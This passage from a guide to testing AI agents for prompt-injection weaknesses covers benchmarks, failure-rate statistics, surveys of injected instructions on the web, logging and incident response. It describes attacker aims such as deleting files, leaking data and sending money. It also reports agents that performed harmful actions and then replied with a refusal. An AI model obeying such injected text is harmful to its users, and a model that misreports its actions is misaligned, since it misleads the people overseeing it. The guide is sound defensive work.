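An agent's final reply is poor evidence of whether it acted safely. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits often carried out a harmful action and then replied with a refusal, so someone reading only the reply would count these runs as safe.

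A second model that reads the record of a run can also misjudge it. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored every run with both a judging model and code that looked for concrete traces of the attack. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge counted 3.2% of attacks as successful and the code counted 11.4%. People who checked a sample found that the judge tended to miss successful attacks. The 3.2% figure was also artificially low because a spending limit had cut runs short. Testers should rely on code where possible, read any runs where the code and the judge disagree themselves, and report unfinished runs separately from safe ones.

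### Measuring useful work as well

Because an agent that does nothing passes every security test, the tester also checks whether the agent finishes the user's task. The tester runs each task twice, once with ordinary content and once with hostile content, and records the result each time. AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test Progent, reports three figures for this reason. *SecOPD* (2026) lists them as task completion without an attack, task completion under attack, and the attack success rate.

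CaMeL, the information-flow system from Google DeepMind, shows why all three are necessary. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, no attacks on it succeeded, but it also completed none of the users' tasks, which the attack success rate alone would not have revealed. *AutoDojo* (2026) points out that CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tasks, so better preparation might have helped.

A defence's effect on task completion also depends on the model. Nguyen and colleagues added explicit instructions to resist injected commands and tested them on tasks chosen because agents were vulnerable on them. The average attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. Task completion rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B.

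A control run helps explain why an attack failed. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo's developers checked that an agent could carry out the attacker's task when a user openly asked for it. Without such a check, testers could mistake a broken mail tool for an agent that refuses to leak mail.

Testers can use existing tools instead of inventing their own attacks. Google recommends tools such as Promptfoo to test for prompt injection and data theft, and Anthropic's Bloom and Petri for longer tasks. It also advises developers to repeat their security tests routinely.

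A change of model, tool or setting should trigger a new test, because results from one setup poorly predict results in another. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in a simple test program and replayed them in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI with the same models and tasks. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) succeeded again. This doesn't prove that the two products are safer, because the researchers replayed only attacks that had already worked and would have missed any that worked only in the products. Some agents also did little useful work in the products, such as GPT-4o-mini, which completed 13.6% of its tasks in Codex CLI.

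### How many clean trials are enough

Even if the expense agent passes every trial, its true failure rate may be above zero. The more trials it runs, the lower the failure rate that could plausibly produce a perfect record.

As with repeated attacks, an agent with a chance *p* of failing each independent trial has a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of passing all *n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

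(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Estimate from 3/*n* | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

A company that will accept a failure rate of at most 1% needs about 300 trials without a failure. If one of the 300 fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1.6%, and the company should find the cause before deciding anything. For an irreversible action, it might require a failure rate of at most 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

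The company should set the limit before the test and keep every result. At a true failure rate of 1%, a set of 300 trials has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. A team that runs up to ten sets, making a trivial change after each failed one, has about a 40% chance of getting a set with no failures without having fixed anything.

Repeating the same attack adds less information than the formula suggests. If the 300 trials are ten attacks run 30 times each, they show fairly well how the agent handles those ten attacks. But they are closer to ten trials as evidence about other attacks of the same kind, and the exact bound for ten trials is 26%.

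Even with 300 different attacks, the bound holds only for the kinds of attack they represent, because real attackers don't choose at random from a tester's list. For example, an agent could pass any number of trials with hostile web pages and still fail when a tool server changes its tool descriptions.

Deterministic guardrails need a different test. If the folder tool has no delete function, the tester can confirm this by reading the code instead of running 300 trials. For a network or folder limit, the tester can issue a harmless forbidden call directly, as if the model had already been fooled, and check that the limit blocks it. If the call succeeds even once, that is enough to reject the setup.

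### What public test suites can show

AgentDojo has 949 test cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's task in simulated applications. Code checks the final state of each simulation, for example whether money has moved. The agent acts through fixed functions, so the benchmark does not include a command line, a real disk or web pages with separate origins.

AgentDojo's tasks are also short. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that they average 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications, and that only six of the 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. A defence can therefore do well by holding the agent to its first plan and ignoring all outside instructions. Li and colleagues' own benchmark has 60 tasks that average 7.1 steps and 3.2 applications, and each requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from outside text. None of the defences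 they tested combined acceptable security with acceptable usefulness. Progent lost much of its usefulness because choosing the right permissions was harder with more tools.

WASP tests browser agents, so it is closer to what an agentic browser does. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) reports success rates of 16% to 86% for mainstream agents, but those agents are now old. WASP places hostile text only in web pages, so it doesn't test hostile text in files, settings or command output.

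INFUSE tests agents on 40 tasks in isolated containers with a real command line. Its 56 attack scenarios place hostile text in file names, file contents, settings, command output and archives. Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without defences, the judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful. The figure for GPT-5 was 26.3%, but GPT-5 still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only the finished work would often have noticed nothing. INFUSE does not include a signed-in browser, and its tasks are mostly programming and system administration.

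| Test suite | Local tools | Tasks across sites |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Simulated files, no command line | Simulated applications, without browser origins |
| WASP | None | Hostile pages in a browser, but no specific measure of leaks between origins |
| INFUSE | Real commands and files in containers | None in a signed-in browser |
| AgentDyn | Simulated files | Simulated mail, banking and web in one task |
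| DTap | Simulated desktops and a command line | Working copies of services such as Gmail and PayPal |

DTap is the broadest of these, with more than 50 simulated environments and 6,682 tasks, of which 3,876 are attacks. Its automated attacker refines each attack, which makes the test harder than one with fixed attack texts. Claude Code had the lowest attack success rate of the agent products tested, at 25.2%. Agents were more vulnerable in mail and chat than in payment and shopping services, which is a concern for an expense agent that reads receipts from email.

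*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that fixed attack texts can give false assurance because they don't adapt to what the agent does. For the expense agent, a sensible minimum would be to test the folder tool with INFUSE and the movement of data between websites with SOPBench, Wang and colleagues' public test set, and then to run trials on the employee's actual tasks. Testing with AgentDojo alone would leave both her disk and her browser sessions untested, even if the agent scored well.

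### Attacks on the live web

Benchmarks measure how an agent responds to attacks, but not how often it will encounter them. In April 2026, Google looked for attacks on the web by searching Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. Its researchers searched for known prompt injection phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and then reviewed the results by hand. They needed the last two steps because most of the initial matches were research papers and articles about prompt injection.

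Most of the genuine instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business, requests for AI systems to stay away, or guidance on how to summarise the page. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to make an agent delete the user's files. Google judged these unsophisticated and thought the destructive ones were unlikely to work. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no count, so the increase may represent few pages. The archive also leaves out most social media and pages that require a login.

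Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes a more serious threat, based on the security company's own monitoring data. The attackers' most common aim was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past automated content moderation (9.5%). Of the 12 cases described in detail, eight had a high or critical severity rating, including two websites that tried to make an agent send $5,000 to the attacker.

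The two accounts are more compatible than they look. Unit 42 rated severity by what the attacker wanted, so a crude instruction on a personal website telling an AI to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent would obey it. Its most elaborate example targeted an advertisement checker, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against one. Unit 42 also sells protection against such attacks. It did not report how many pages it had scanned, so its percentages don't show how common the attacks are.

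*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. Most of the instructions came from a few repeated templates, and many served harmless purposes such as protecting a site's content. In 5,200 controlled trials with 13 models, the models complied at most 8% of the time. Smaller models that received pages as plain text complied most often.

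If one page in 100,000 contains an injected instruction, an agent that reads 50 random pages a day would encounter one about every five and a half years. But an agent doesn't read random pages, and an attacker who wants the employee's data can email her directly. None of the three studies covers private mail or measures how many deployed agents followed injected instructions, so the low rate is reassuring mainly for ordinary browsing on public sites.

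### What to log

An investigator needs to reconstruct what the agent read, what it did and why the system allowed it. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, uses a compact record for each tool call: the tool, its inputs, the defence's decision, the final action and the outcome. For a deployed agent, the host application should add:

- the time and the user's request
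- the origin or file from which each piece of content came
- each permission prompt, with the answer and who gave it
- the network destination of any data sent
- the versions of the model, host application and tools, and the settings in force

The agent should not be able to edit these logs, and they should leave out passwords and keys. Google recommends combining live alerts with later log analysis, since an attack often makes an agent behave unusually. For the expense agent, a request to a new site or a sudden burst of file reads should trigger an alert. A false claim for a plausible amount would not stand out, so the company still has to compare claims with receipts.

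Logs can contain the hostile text, so if an investigator asks another AI agent to summarise them, that agent may be exposed to the same attack. Yang and colleagues designed their scanner to treat everything it examines as untrusted. An AI system that reads logs should do the same, and it should have no access to live accounts.

### After a suspected attack

1. **Stop the agent.** This includes scheduled tasks and copies on other devices. It has to come first, because an agent that is still running may read the new passwords.
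2. **Save the evidence.** Copy the logs, memory and settings before cleaning anything.
3. **End its sessions.** Use each service's option to sign out everywhere. Deleting cookies from the browser doesn't cancel a copy that an attacker has stolen.
4. **Replace credentials.** From a different device, change the passwords and keys the agent could reach, and withdraw access from any connected app the user doesn't recognise.
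5. **Check for planted text and changed settings.** Look through the agent's memory, permission rules, trusted sites, connected tools and project files, as well as forwarding rules in the mailbox.
6. **Find out what happened.** Compare the agent's log with each service's own activity record, reverse what can be reversed, and tell the people whose data leaked.

After signing in again, the user should check whose account is open. Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack that silently logs the user in to an attacker's account, and changing passwords wouldn't undo that login.

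An agent's memory needs particular care because planted text may no longer look suspicious there. Franziska Roesner told the University of Washington that some agents mixed information from different websites, probably because they revise and compress their memories. An instruction that the agent would have rejected on a web page could later appear in its memory without any sign of its source. Restoring a copy of the memory from before the attack, or clearing it, is therefore safer than searching for the planted text.

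Before the employee uses the agent again, the tester should add the incident to the acceptance test and repeat the test with the repair in place.

### How vendors respond to reports

Fixing a flaw often depends on the vendor, and vendors disagree about what counts as a flaw. Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave the makers of the seven agentic browsers they tested more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings and sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper came out, and the university later reported that Perplexity had also declined. The project's web page lists Firefox under both "declined" and "no reply", but according to both the paper and the university, it did not reply.

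OpenAI's requirement that reports include a complete prompt injection makes sense for sorting large numbers of them, since many describe problems that nobody could exploit. It works badly when the reported flaw is a missing boundary between websites. That boundary matters most when somebody finds text that fools the model, and a vendor that waits for such text before adding the boundary has to redesign its product while people are already using the attack.

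Other vendors decline reports because they consider the behaviour intended or outside their *threat model*, the list of attackers and failures that a product is meant to withstand. Microsoft declined the EMBRACE report on VS Code on these grounds. *PleaseFix* (Callahan, 2026) reports that some vendors promised fixes in response to Zenity's August 2026 findings, while others called the behaviour intended. Even if a vendor is right that it never promised a protection, the user's files are just as exposed. An assessor should treat each declined report as a known weakness with no fix coming, and either block that route with another limit or stop using the feature.

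Vendors can also be slow with ordinary security updates. Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers run versions of Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. An attacker who steers the agent to a hostile page could then take over the browser through a flaw that Google has already described publicly. A browser based on a Chromium version older than 147 may also lack Chrome's permission check for WebSocket connections to local tools.

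Before approving an agentic browser, an assessor should compare its Chromium version with the current Chrome release and check again over several weeks to see how quickly updates arrive. The vendor should also be able to name the version that fixed each published flaw. If it can't, the assessor has to run the relevant public test or assume the flaw is still there.
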